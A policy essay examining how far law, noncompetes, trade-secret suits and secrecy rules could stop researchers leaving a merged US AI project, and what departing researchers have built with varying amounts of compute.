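MacKenzie and Spinardi were writing about weapons, and Kemp about one way of making the material that goes into them. A country could manage to make the material and still struggle to build a weapon. But the two arguments agree more than they seem to. MacKenzie and Spinardi say that newcomers must develop tacit knowledge for themselves, and the engineers Kemp studied did so by building machines that failed and finding out why. Kemp estimates that this took roughly 10 to 20 people one to two years for a simple centrifuge, so tacit knowledge was a real obstacle, but one that took fairly little effort to overcome.

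Even with Khan, Pakistan's engineers also had to learn by doing, and they were working on a more difficult machine that somebody else had designed. Montgomery points out that a recipient of foreign plans can end up committed to a design that does not suit its own factories. An AI company that hired a researcher from a merged project might have a milder version of this problem if it rebuilt its training system around methods developed for different chips and a much larger team.

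### Replies to Kemp

Kemp's critics mostly dispute how well a country's theoretical ability predicts what it will do. The presentation *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation* argues that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges themselves and relied on illicit purchases abroad. Governments worry most about these countries, so learning that Sweden could have built centrifuges alone would not be very reassuring or relevant.

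Kemp could answer that buying something doesn't prove a country was unable to make it. North Korea later succeeded in making its own parts, which partly supports him. Montgomery, who uses Kemp's figures but gives more weight to the obstacles, thinks such countries wanted shortcuts because they lacked confidence in their own industry. That would also explain why foreign help so often disappoints, since the governments that most want it tend to be least able to use it.

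The disagreement over export controls is narrower than the title of Kemp's article suggests. Jenkins notes that Kemp does not want to abolish them. Kemp accepts that they force countries to spend time on problems they could otherwise avoid, and that they can keep advanced centrifuges out of reach. He also told MIT News that a state must know how to run a research programme, which remains hard. Libya failed at this, and Iraq possibly did too.

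Both sides therefore expect the outcome to depend a good deal on the recipient's own organisation. This is the fourth link in the chain from an objection to lost time, where a rival must be able to use what a leaver knows. Libya bought plans and parts but never built a working enrichment plant. A foreign government that hired a dozen researchers from a merged AI project and put them in a badly run institute would probably get similarly poor results.

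### A fixed target and a moving one

The amount of enriched uranium needed for a bomb stayed the same, so a country could still produce it with a centrifuge design that Urenco no longer wanted. Kemp, quoted in Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), writes that the technologies needed to make nuclear weapons "have remained static" while countries' own abilities have steadily grown. Countries that started late therefore had an easier job than those that started early.

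A lab that wants to match the best AI models has no such advantage, because its competitors keep improving. A departing researcher's knowledge loses value as her old lab replaces its methods and other labs publish similar ones. Suppose, for illustration, that it loses half its value every year. A rival that took three months to use it would get about 84 per cent of the original value, and one that took two years would get 25 per cent. A rival that took as long as Pakistan did would get less than 2 per cent.

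The real rate is unknown, and it must be higher for algorithmic secrets than for tacit knowledge. Still, a rival has to absorb AI knowledge quickly to gain much from it. That favours companies that already have chips, colleagues and a working research programme over governments that would have to build a programme around the new arrivals.

Kemp's results also depend on basic centrifuges needing no exotic tools or materials. By contrast, only a handful of companies can make the most advanced AI chips, and twenty engineers with public information could not train a frontier model without them. But a well-equipped lab can reproduce a new kind of model within months, as DeepSeek and others have shown. Controls on chips could restrain a rival in AI even where controls on centrifuge parts failed, and they would also reduce what the rival could do with a researcher who joined it from another lab.

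But some groups do not need a frontier model. A group that wants a model good enough to carry out a particular kind of cyberattack has a fixed target, like a country that wants one bomb, and reaching it becomes easier each year as chips improve and methods spread. A researcher who left a lab two years ago may still know everything such a group needs.

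## California's ban on noncompete agreements

If AI knowledge loses much of its value within a year or two, an employer can protect much of it by keeping a departing researcher away from competitors for that long. In most American states, a company can try to do this with a noncompete agreement, a contract that bars an employee from joining or founding a competitor for a time after leaving. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are headquartered, has refused to enforce such agreements since 1872.

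California's ban on noncompete agreements lets researchers change labs almost at will, though they are not allowed to take a lab's secrets with them. Congress could probably lift the ban for a merged project. But a noncompete works only where a court will enforce it, so it would mostly keep researchers out of American startups. Some of them might go abroad instead.

### Section 16600 and the Edwards case

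California judges once upheld reasonable noncompetes, as judges in many other states still do. The legislature ended this in 1872 with a provision of the state's new Civil Code, now section 16600 of the Business and Professions Code. The provision voids any contract to the extent that it stops a person from doing any lawful work. The exceptions mainly cover people who sell a company or leave a partnership.

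Employers spent more than a century looking for exceptions to this rule, and the California Supreme Court rejected the most promising one in *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen LLP* (2008). Raymond Edwards was a tax manager in the Los Angeles office of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm. He had agreed not to do work for his recent clients for 18 months after leaving. In 2002 prosecutors indicted the firm over the Enron scandal, and it arranged to sell his group to the bank HSBC. Andersen would release Edwards from his agreement only if he gave up all claims against the firm. He refused, so Andersen fired him and HSBC withdrew its job offer.

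Andersen argued that the agreement was lawful because Edwards could still practise accounting for anybody else. Federal judges had accepted similar arguments, and in 1999 they let IBM enforce a contract that made employees forfeit stock options if they joined a competitor within six months. The state court rejected this reasoning and held that even a narrow limit on whom people may work for is void unless one of the statute's exceptions applies. It did not decide whether employers could use a noncompete that was necessary to protect trade secrets, though lower courts have since doubted that they could.

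The court also relied on its 1965 ruling that a company could not cancel a retired employee's pension because he had gone to work for a competitor. If state law applied to a merged project, the same reasoning would limit how it could use money to keep researchers. The project could pay them in instalments and stop when they quit, but it probably could not keep paying those who retired while cutting off those who joined a rival.

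### Contracts signed outside California

Two state laws that took effect in January 2024 extended the ban. AB 1076 wrote the Edwards rule into statute and required employers to tell their staff that existing noncompetes were void. SB 699 made noncompetes unenforceable in California wherever and whenever the employee signed them. An employer that tries to enforce one can owe damages and legal fees. According to the law firm Proskauer, legislators wanted to protect California companies from out-of-state employers trying to stop them from hiring.

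Courts outside California have not always applied its ban. Michael Hermalyn, an executive at the betting company DraftKings, worked in New York under a contract governed by Massachusetts law. Shortly before resigning to join a California competitor, he allegedly leased an apartment in California, got a driving licence and registered to vote there. A federal appeals court upheld his noncompete in September 2024. He had asked the court to at least exclude California from enforcement, but it said this would defeat the noncompete's purpose, according to Greenberg Traurig's *First Circuit Denies Extraterritorial Effect of California Noncompete Law* (2024).

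People with stronger ties to California have done better in court. Lisa Carrandi moved there while still working for a Georgia company, and in August 2025 another appeals court ruled that judges need not apply Georgia law to her claim under the California statute (Bloomberg Law, *California Noncompete Case Beats Georgia Choice-of-Law*, 2025). In June 2026 a North Carolina judge held a local biotechnology company liable for trying to enforce restrictions on a co-founder. The company had chosen California law in its own contract (Seyfarth, *Liability Knows No Borders*, 2026). Smith, Mufson and DiGennaro noted in *California’s Noncompete Ban Getting Sidestepped in Court Rulings* (2025) that no out-of-state employer had yet challenged SB 699 as unconstitutional.

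A government could therefore weaken the ban's effect without changing the law, by putting the merged project in a state such as Texas and hiring people there under Texas law. The rulings so far suggest that judges would enforce those contracts against someone who had never worked in California. It is much less clear from these rulings whether judges would enforce the contracts against researchers whom the project had moved from San Francisco.

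### The eight engineers who left Shockley

In 1956 William Shockley, who shared that year's Nobel Prize in Physics for work on the transistor, opened a laboratory in Mountain View to make transistors from silicon. He hired excellent young scientists but managed them badly. He distrusted them and shifted effort from silicon transistors to a complicated diode of his own design. Eight of the scientists resigned in September 1957. Fairchild Camera and Instrument, an East Coast company, put up about $1.4 million and founded Fairchild Semiconductor with them a short drive away.

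Fairchild was selling silicon transistors to IBM the following year. By the end of 1959 Jean Hoerni, one of the eight, had devised a much better way of making them, and his colleague Robert Noyce had used it to design a practical integrated circuit. Shockley's laboratory never made a profit. In 1968 Noyce and Gordon Moore, another of the eight, left Fairchild in turn and founded Intel.

The eight had learned to work with silicon at Shockley's expense, and California law would have voided any promise not to use that experience at a competitor. They also left as a group, so they kept the colleagues they needed, and they found an investor to pay for equipment. A single engineer who left with the same knowledge would probably have achieved much less.

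### Gilson's explanation of Silicon Valley

Economists and historians have long asked why Silicon Valley overtook Route 128, the cluster of electronics companies around Boston that once rivalled it. In 1994 AnnaLee Saxenian, who studies regional economies, gave the influential answer that engineers in California moved constantly between companies and spread what they knew, whereas those in Massachusetts tended to spend their careers at one large firm. She attributed this difference to culture.

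Gilson (1999), in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts*, argued that the law had shaped the culture, since Massachusetts enforced noncompetes and California did not. Gilson wrote that anyone can read a published discovery from anywhere, but tacit knowledge moves best with the people who hold it, so rules about changing jobs affect how quickly it spreads. A company would like to hire its competitors' engineers while keeping its own, so it has little reason to give up noncompetes unless its competitors do too. California's ban took noncompetes away from every company at once. Legislators had not planned this, because they passed the ban decades before the electronics industry existed.

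The AI industry now works much as Gilson described. In the summer of 2026, Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left for Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. Lilian Weng, a Thinking Machines co-founder, returned to OpenAI soon afterwards. Each lab loses people this way but also benefits when its competitors do.

The evidence that the law caused Silicon Valley's success is weaker than the argument's popularity suggests. Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer compared monthly job changes in 20 large metropolitan areas and found that computer workers changed jobs more often within California's clusters, but they could not rule out local culture as the reason. The San Francisco Fed, the regional central bank, objected that cultural explanations in general don't explain where the culture came from. North Dakota has had a similar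 ban for about as long but has not developed a Silicon Valley, so the law alone can't have been enough.

The law professors Jonathan Barnett and Ted Sichelman argued in 2020 that noncompete law could not explain why the two regions diverged. Many of the Boston companies also struggled because they made minicomputers, which personal computers largely replaced in the 1980s. Gilson also warned that weaker protection reduces a company's reward for doing research, and that other states might not succeed by copying California's rule.

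If Gilson was even partly right, a forced merger would have a drawback unrelated to foreign rivals. Researchers who move from Google to Anthropic today take knowledge to another American lab. A merger would end that exchange, although staff could share methods more openly within the single project. The project would depend on its managers to spread good ideas that job changes now spread without anyone's permission.

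### Michigan's change of law

Michigan provides better evidence because it changed its law by accident. It had banned noncompetes since 1905, but in March 1985 the legislature passed an antitrust reform that repealed the old statute, including the ban. A Michigan lawyer recalled that "we backed our way into it", and more than 20 pages of legislative analysis never mention noncompetes.

Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2008), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment*, treated Michigan's repeal of its noncompete ban as a natural experiment. They used several decades of patent records to track inventors as they changed employers. They compared the change in Michigan with that in states that still did not enforce noncompetes over the same period, and allowed for the troubles of the car industry. After the repeal, inventors in Michigan became less likely to change employers. Later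 accounts usually put the fall at about 8 per cent.

The effect was strongest for inventors with company-specific skills and those working in a narrow technical field. Marx and colleagues give the example of a speech-recognition scientist, whose likely employers nearly all compete with the current one, whereas an ordinary programmer can find work in another industry. Researchers who train frontier models resemble the speech scientist, so a noncompete would probably restrict them more than the average Michigan inventor.

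An 8 per cent fall means that about 92 inventors moved for every 100 who would have moved otherwise. Some inventors had probably never signed a noncompete, so the effect on those who had was presumably larger. Patent records also miss people who move without patenting anything afterwards. Barnett and Sichelman doubt that such studies establish that noncompetes reduce mobility or innovation at all. On this evidence, ordinary noncompetes slow the movement of researchers but come nowhere near stopping it.

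Later research on the same repeal found that once Michigan enforced noncompetes, more of its inventors moved to states that did not. The effect was strongest among inventors who collaborated widely and whose work had the most impact. If Congress imposed noncompetes on AI researchers throughout the United States, they would have to move to another country to escape them. Moving to Toronto or Paris is much harder than moving from Detroit to San Jose, so the proportion who left would surely be smaller. But those who left might include some of the best researchers, and they would join foreign labs, whereas the inventors who left Michigan moved to other American states.

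### What California still punishes

California enforces confidentiality agreements and lets companies sue people who take or use their trade secrets. A trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* says that model weights and unpublished training methods easily meet this test. A researcher who memorises a secret method and rebuilds it for a new employer can break the law even without copying any files.

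Courts in some other states block an employee from taking a new job when they think the employee could not do it without using the old company's secrets. Lawyers call this theory inevitable disclosure. In 1995 a federal appeals court in Chicago upheld an order that kept a PepsiCo manager out of a similar job at Quaker for about five months. A California appeals court rejected the theory in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* in 2002 because it would have turned a confidentiality agreement into a noncompete. Federal trade-secret law also forbids judges to bar someone from a job merely because of what that person knows.

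The dispute between xAI and OpenAI shows how much protection this leaves a lab. Eight people left xAI for OpenAI in the summer of 2025. According to xAI, one of them, Xuechen Li, uploaded its entire source code to a personal cloud account, and another, Jimmy Fraiture, copied code to his own device. xAI sued Li and then OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case against OpenAI in February 2026 because xAI had described what the employees did before they joined OpenAI, but nothing OpenAI had done.

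xAI tried again, adding that OpenAI had asked Li about his past work. Lin dismissed the revised suit on 15 June, calling such questions a "routine" part of hiring, and did not allow another revision, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). xAI appealed in July (MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026)). Apple has since accused OpenAI in a separate suit of using Apple's internal codenames to draw secrets out of job candidates.

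xAI did much better against Li himself. It quickly obtained an order barring him from any job at OpenAI until xAI had confirmed that he no longer held its files, and OpenAI withdrew its offer. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* points out that this success weakened the case against OpenAI, since a man who never started work there could hardly have given it anything.

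Even a lab whose suit survived would struggle to prove that a competitor had used its method. Beck Reed Riden suggests looking for progress too fast to have been made without copying. In a 2019 case about self-driving cars, a judge accepted that a startup could not have developed its advanced driving abilities independently in the ten weeks after a key employee left the plaintiff. This is harder to infer in AI, where every lab constantly releases new abilities and may have found the same method itself. A lab abroad could also ignore the suit if it had no American business to lose.

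Stealing trade secrets is a crime. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, took thousands of pages about the chips and software in the company's AI data centres while a Chinese startup was trying to recruit him. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage. The judge threw out the espionage counts in August for lack of evidence that Ding intended to help the Chinese government or knew he would, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

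Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison, but on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to a year less a day, with nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). A California engineer who took more than 3,600 files, and pleaded guilty to stealing missile-detection technology developed for the government, received 46 months, according to the Department of Justice. Theft from a state project might well bring a heavier sentence than theft from Google did, though two cases cannot establish a rule.

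Investigators could trace the files in Ding's case and in Li's. They have much less evidence when a researcher copies nothing but remembers, six months into a new job, which experiment is worth running.

### Noncompetes at Google DeepMind in London

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and English judges will enforce a noncompete if it goes no further than the employer reasonably needs. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had given some staff in Britain six-month noncompetes and some senior researchers year-long ones, and that it kept paying them during that time. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote that DeepMind staff contacted him every week in despair over how to escape their notice periods and noncompetes, and he urged others not to sign such contracts.

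If knowledge loses half its value in a year, as in the earlier illustration, six months of enforced idleness reduces what a researcher takes to a competitor by about 30 per cent, and a year reduces it by half. The lab pays only a salary for this benefit, but the delay does less to protect tacit knowledge, which ages more slowly. It also causes resentment, because the researchers who most want to leave have to wait longest before they can do the work they care about.

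In a forced merger, the US government could order Google to transfer the files and computing budget of DeepMind's London staff, but it has no authority to make people in Britain work for an American state project. Their contracts might bar them from working for competitors for up to a year. After that, they could join or found a lab in London, perhaps with the British government's help.

### Could Congress lift California's ban?

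Valid federal law overrides state law, and AI labs do business across state lines. Congress could therefore make noncompetes enforceable in California for everyone who signs a contract with the merged project.

The president would have trouble imposing noncompetes on AI staff without Congress. The Defense Production Act lets the president make companies accept government contracts, but that power expressly excludes employment contracts. A regulation would face a different obstacle. In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, adopted a rule banning nearly all noncompetes nationwide. A federal judge in Texas set the rule aside that August, ruling that Congress had never given the commission such power. The commission dropped its appeal in September 2025 and now challenges individual companies' agreements. A rule that imposed noncompetes on AI staff would probably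 fail for a similar reason.

Congress has shown more interest in banning noncompetes than in expanding their use. In 2025, senators from both parties reintroduced the Workforce Mobility Act, which would ban most noncompetes. Earlier versions failed, and Congress has not enacted this one.

Intelligence work offers a closer precedent. Since 2022, federal law has barred people who held certain posts in American intelligence agencies from working for a foreign government for at least 30 months after they leave. Congress passed the law after former American intelligence officers helped the United Arab Emirates hack its opponents. A version for AI staff would also need to cover private foreign labs, but the principle that people can accept such limits when they take a sensitive job is well established.

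Researchers who refuse to join the project are a harder case. They would have accepted nothing from the government, which would be trying to keep them out of their profession because of what they had learned at a private company. No court has ruled on such a law. Congress could not name the researchers it was worried about in the law, because the Constitution forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that punish particular people without a trial. In 1946 the Supreme Court used that clause to strike down a law cutting off the pay of three named officials whom Congress considered subversive.

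### Buying out employees who own shares

Section 16601 of the same California code makes an exception that could matter a great deal in a merger. An owner who sells their entire interest in a business may agree not to compete with the buyer in the area where the business operates. The exception exists because the reputation and customers a buyer pays for would lose much of their value if the seller opened a competing business nearby. The judges in Edwards described a 1992 case in which a court enforced a noncompete against an employee who had sold all his shares for $500,000, even though the company had since fired him.

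Many AI researchers own shares, but a buyout would not necessarily bring them all within the exception, because California judges look closely at such arrangements. In 1984 they refused to enforce a noncompete against a doctor whose clinic had required him to buy shares, because they saw the purchase as a way to evade the ban. In 2001 they rejected one because the price paid for a departing doctor's shares included nothing for goodwill, the value of the practice's reputation and customers.

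A founder who sold 10% of an AI company would almost certainly fall within the exception, but an engineer who sold 0.01% is a much harder case. If the company were worth $500 billion, the engineer's shares would be worth $50 million, 100 times what the employee in the 1992 case received. But they would be so small a part of the business that a judge might doubt whether the engineer was really selling its goodwill. No California court has decided a case like this. The government also could not rely on unvested shares, because the employee does not own them.

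The exception also depends on the seller's agreement not to compete, and a forced merger might not produce one. If the state confiscated the shares, employees would have agreed to nothing. If it took the shares and paid the fair price that the Constitution requires, employees could accept the money and still refuse to sign a noncompete. The government could offer a premium to those who signed. Withholding part of the fair price from those who refused is untested, and a court would probably be suspicious of it.

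### Classification and secrecy for life

Under the current presidential order, officials can classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced. Most of what the labs know therefore can't be classified today. After a merger, the project's new methods could be classified, and staff would sign lifelong secrecy agreements.

The Supreme Court strongly backed government secrecy agreements in *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had promised not to publish anything about the agency without its approval. In 1977 he published a book about the fall of Saigon without asking. The government accepted for the purposes of the case that the book revealed no classified information, but the court still ordered him to hand over everything he had earned from it because he had broken his promise.

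The Snepp ruling gives a state project strong control over what its former staff publish. An open-source researcher who had once worked there might have to submit every paper for review, which could take months. But Snepp remained free to take any job he liked, and so would an AI researcher bound by a secrecy agreement. The agreement would bar her from revealing the project's methods but not from using her general skill at running experiments, and nobody has found a precise line between the two. It would also be hard to enforce if she moved to a country that will not extradite her.

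There is also a gap for knowledge from before the merger, since a researcher who resigned on the day it was announced would have signed only a company confidentiality agreement. Nuclear weapons are the one field in which American law treats information as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even a private citizen with no government contract. In 1979 the government tried to use that law to stop a magazine from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case when similar material appeared elsewhere, so no appeals court has decided whether the rule is compatible with free speech. A similar statute for AI would face the same doubt, and far more people already know the material it would cover.

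### The ban on forced labour

The Thirteenth Amendment, adopted in 1865, forbids slavery and involuntary servitude except as punishment for a crime. In 1911 the Supreme Court used it to strike down an Alabama law that could send workers to prison for fraud if they took an advance on their wages and then quit. A state may make people pay damages for breaking a contract, but it may not threaten them with prison to keep them at work. Congress therefore could not make it a crime to resign from a civilian AI project. A noncompete is different because an employee who has signed one can still quit.

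Military service is the main exception. The Supreme Court upheld the draft in 1918, and in 1950, during the Korean War, Congress passed a special draft for doctors and dentists. The army refused to make one drafted doctor an officer because he would not say whether he had been a Communist, and in 1953 the Supreme Court declined to release him. Congress could perhaps draft machine-learning researchers in the same way and assign them to a military laboratory, though it has never drafted people to do research for a project that was military only in name.

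Congress would not draft civilians into industry even during the Second World War. In January 1944 President Roosevelt asked for a national service law that would let the government assign any able-bodied adult to war work, but Congress never passed one. A draft would also miss many AI researchers. American draft law covers only men, so Congress would have to change it to include women. It also exempts foreigners on temporary visas, who could go home if threatened with a draft.

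## What departing researchers have built, with and without frontier compute

American law could delay many of the researchers who wanted to leave a merged project, but it could not stop them all from leaving. The harm done by those who left would depend on what they could build elsewhere. Since 2021, researchers who left OpenAI, Google and Meta have founded several AI companies, with very different results. Anthropic's newest public model scores 65, the highest of 74 models, on an index that combines nine tests, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a page by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis. Thinking Machines, whose founders were about as distinguished as Anthropic's, released a small model in November 2026 that scores 20.

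Much of the difference comes from frontier compute, the number of AI chips needed to train and test a model as good as the current best. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI when a leading model was still fairly cheap to train. A group that left a merged project now would need well over a thousand times as much computing to train one, and only a few companies and states could supply it.

### Anthropic and xAI

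Anthropic's seven founders included Dario Amodei, who had run research at OpenAI, and Tom Brown, who had led the engineering of GPT-3, the most capable language model of its day. They raised $124 million in the spring of 2021 and $580 million a year later. The company released its first model, Claude, in March 2023, and a year after that Claude 3 Opus beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on many standard tests. In a table by Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet set a record in October 2024 among models that answer without first reasoning at length, but Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash beat it that December.

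The founders therefore needed about two years to release a product and three to reach the frontier. Their timing helped a great deal. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations (single additions or multiplications), which a thousand of the best chips of 2021 could do in about a month. Brown and his colleagues knew how to build the leading model, and their first $124 million was enough to build another like it. As training costs rose, they kept up with billions of dollars and a large supply of chips from Google and Amazon.

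Elon Musk started later and had to spend far more. He announced xAI in July 2023 with 11 other founders, most of whom had worked at DeepMind, OpenAI, Google or Microsoft. Their first model came out within four months but was only about as good as the free version of ChatGPT. In 2024 xAI raised about $12 billion and built a data centre in Memphis with 100,000 Nvidia chips, then doubled it. It trained Grok 3 there, and the model was competitive with the best when it came out in February 2025, 19 months after Musk's announcement.

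At least half of xAI's founders had left by February 2026, yet the company, now part of Musk's SpaceX, remained competitive with the leading labs. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave its Grok 4.6 a score of 61, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and five points behind the leader. The original researchers may have mattered most in the first two years, after which a company with 200,000 chips could hire others.

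### Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and longtime chief scientist of OpenAI, left in 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence with two colleagues. Investors gave the company $1 billion within three months and another $2 billion in 2025, when it had about 20 employees. It uses Google's chips. The company said at its founding that its first product would be a safe superintelligence, so outsiders have no model to test and cannot judge its progress. Its chief executive left for Meta in 2025, according to Axios.

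Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines in February 2025 with about 30 people, many of them from OpenAI. They raised $2 billion that July. Their first product was a service that helped customers adapt open models made by others, so it did not need a frontier model. Lilian Weng left in the summer of 2026, the fourth co-founder to do so within a year.

The small model, Inkling 2 Mini, scores only 20, but no model that uses so few parameters for each word scores higher. Artificial Analysis (2026) describes it as a looped transformer, a network that passes its data through the same layers several times. Such a result is what one would expect from very good researchers who are short of chips, and everyone else can study the model because the company published the weights. Its small size does not show that Thinking Machines was unable to build a larger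 one.

Both companies also show how hard it is for a group of departing researchers to stay together. Researchers who quit a merged project for a startup would keep getting offers from anyone with more chips, and those offers might well come from abroad.

### Meta's hiring in 2025

Meta already had the chips and set out to hire researchers. In June 2025 it invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new superintelligence lab. Within weeks the lab had recruited more than a dozen researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta expected to own more than 1.3 million AI chips by the end of 2025, and it budgeted $115–135 billion for capital spending in 2026, according to a summary on daily.dev.

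The lab's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026. It ranked fourth on Artificial Analysis's index but was weaker at coding and long autonomous tasks, according to *Life After Llama*. By August, a third version had tied Meta with xAI for third place among American labs, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026). A fourth scored 61 in September, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, in a comparison by Artificial Analysis (2026). jhallard's judgement that Meta's expensive recruits had failed to return it to the frontier was fair in early 2026, but it predates all of these releases.

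In late October, Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt the index so that 60 per cent of it relied on private questions or withheld answers, which are harder for a lab to prepare for. The September model now scores 37 (Artificial Analysis, *Muse Spark 1.3*). Its successor, Muse Wonder, scores 44 (Artificial Analysis, *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36*, 2026), 21 points below Claude Fable 5.2.

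That gap overstates Meta's problem, because Muse Wonder is not its best model. Muse Wonder Full scored 56 on the old index in October, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53 and two points behind Claude Opus 5.5 (Chen, 2026, *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*). On the new index, GPT-6 Astra scored 57. Muse Wonder Full can't have scored more than 50, because that was the best result for any lab except Anthropic and OpenAI. Meta is therefore just behind the leaders on the old index but well behind them on the new one, which is probably the better guide.

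Even by the less flattering figure, Meta recovered. Its last models before the hiring spree had disappointed, and about a year later it was competing for third place in America. Nobody can tell how much of the recovery came from the recruits and how much from the money, and several of the recruits soon left, some for OpenAI. But Meta's experience suggests that a company with plenty of chips and a weak research team can gain a lot from hiring a few dozen people, though not enough to take the lead.

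### Open-weight groups

Some researchers who objected to a government monopoly would want to publish their work, and several groups would take them. Mistral is the most successful of those founded by departing researchers. Arthur Mensch left DeepMind in 2023 and started it in Paris with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who had worked on Meta's open Llama models. They raised €105 million in four weeks. Their first model, released in September, beat a Llama model nearly twice its size, and by December they had a second model that roughly matched GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had released a year earlier. They published the weights of both their models.

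EleutherAI, which volunteers started on a chat server in 2020, had almost no money. A cloud company lent the group chips, and in February 2022 the group published a model with 20 billion parameters, trained on 96 of them. GPT-3 was nearly nine times larger and almost two years older. EleutherAI produced useful research and training data, but it could not keep up with the big labs once a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars.

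Open groups have since fallen further behind in absolute terms, though Chinese companies now publish strong models. On 27 October the best downloadable model scored 32, 26 points below the leader, so Mistral's open models scored no higher than 32.

| Group | Money and chips | First competitive model | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2021) | $704 million in its first two rounds; later billions, and chips from Google and Amazon | About three years | First, at 65 |
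| xAI (2023) | About $12 billion in 2024; 100,000 chips, then 200,000 | 19 months | 61 on the old index in September, five points behind the leader |
| Mistral (2023) | €105 million at the start; rented chips | Eight months, to match a year-old model | Open models at 32 or below |
| Safe Superintelligence (2024) | $3 billion; Google's chips | None published | No public score |
| Thinking Machines (2025) | $2 billion; number of chips unpublished | None at the frontier | Small open model at 20 |
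| Meta's new lab (2025) | $115–135 billion of capital spending planned for 2026; over a million chips | 9 to 14 months | Muse Wonder at 44; a stronger model at 50 or below |

Anthropic and xAI, the two groups that departing researchers took from nothing to the frontier, both ended up with enormous numbers of chips. The table can't prove that the chips caused their success, because it covers so few cases and because success tends to attract the money that buys chips.

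### How long a training run takes

The length of a training run is the total number of operations divided by the number of chips and by the useful operations each chip performs per second. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took 5 × 10^26 operations. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, roughly 40 per cent of its theoretical maximum, because it spends time waiting for data. A hundred thousand H100s would finish a run of Grok 4's size in about 145 days. Ten thousand would take about four years, and 1,000 would take about 40 years.

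Suppose a departing researcher brings an algorithmic secret that cuts the computing needed by two-thirds. The group with 10,000 chips could then finish in about 16 months, but the group with 1,000 chips would still need 13 years.

Leading models have grown since Grok 4, but the labs don't publish figures for 2026, so the best available estimate is an extrapolation. Training compute for leading models grew four- to fivefold a year over the 2010s and early 2020s, and another year of fourfold growth would take Grok 4's figure to 2 × 10^27 operations. Growth may have been slower, since labs have been spending more on the later stages of training and on letting models reason for longer. Chips have also improved, and a newer Nvidia chip at the same efficiency delivers about 9 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

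| Chips | 5 × 10^26 operations, H100 chips | The same, with a threefold saving | 2 × 10^27 operations, newer chips | The same, with a threefold saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 145 days | 48 days | 8 months | 3 months |
| 10,000 | 4 years | 16 months | 7 years | 28 months |
| 1,000 | 40 years | 13 years | 70 years | 23 years |

These times cover only the final run, and most of a lab's research computing goes to experiments. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only a minority of that went to the final runs of its released models. If experiments use two operations for every one in the final run, all the times in the table triple. A group with 10,000 H100s would then need 12 years to build a model like Grok 4, or four with the secret, assuming the secret also reduces the computing needed for experiments.

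A researcher's tacit knowledge of what had already failed might let the group skip half of the experiments, which would cut the four years to about two years and eight months. In this example, the secret would save eight years and the tacit knowledge another 16 months. Even with both, a group that started today would not reach the level of a mid-2025 model until the summer of 2029.

The eight-year figure greatly overstates the marginal leakage, because the group would not have spent those years waiting. Researchers at Epoch AI and MIT estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the computing needed for a given performance about every eight months, nearly a threefold saving each year. If published methods improve at roughly that rate, a rival that hired nobody would have the same saving about a year later. A secret method that cuts computing threefold would then give a lead of roughly a year,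 or less if other labs are already close to finding it.

The secret would save a company with 100,000 chips less calendar time per run than it would save the small group, about three months in the first example. But the company could use the freed chips for other work immediately, while the small group would still be waiting for its first result. A departing researcher who joins a large lab is therefore more dangerous than one who founds a small lab, even though the percentage saving is the same.

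### Getting by with fewer chips

Startups without their own chips can rent them. A run of 5 × 10^26 operations takes about 350 million chip-hours, which would cost $700 million at $2 an hour. Experiments would raise the total to $2.1 billion, about what Thinking Machines raised in 2025. A run of 2026 size, on newer chips at $4 an hour, would cost around $7.4 billion in total. If secrets cut that to a third, the cost would be $2.5 billion, which a famous team could probably raise. Secrets may therefore matter most to startups that can almost afford a frontier model.

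A government that had just merged the labs could close this route at home, since it would control many of the largest data centres and could put its own project first in the queue for chips. jhallard thinks that orders for new chips take months or years to redirect, but that the state could hand an existing data centre to a new user within weeks if that user was ready to run it. Abroad, the government could make cloud companies check their customers as a condition of buying American chips. It would have little control over chips already in other countries, and none over chips made in China.

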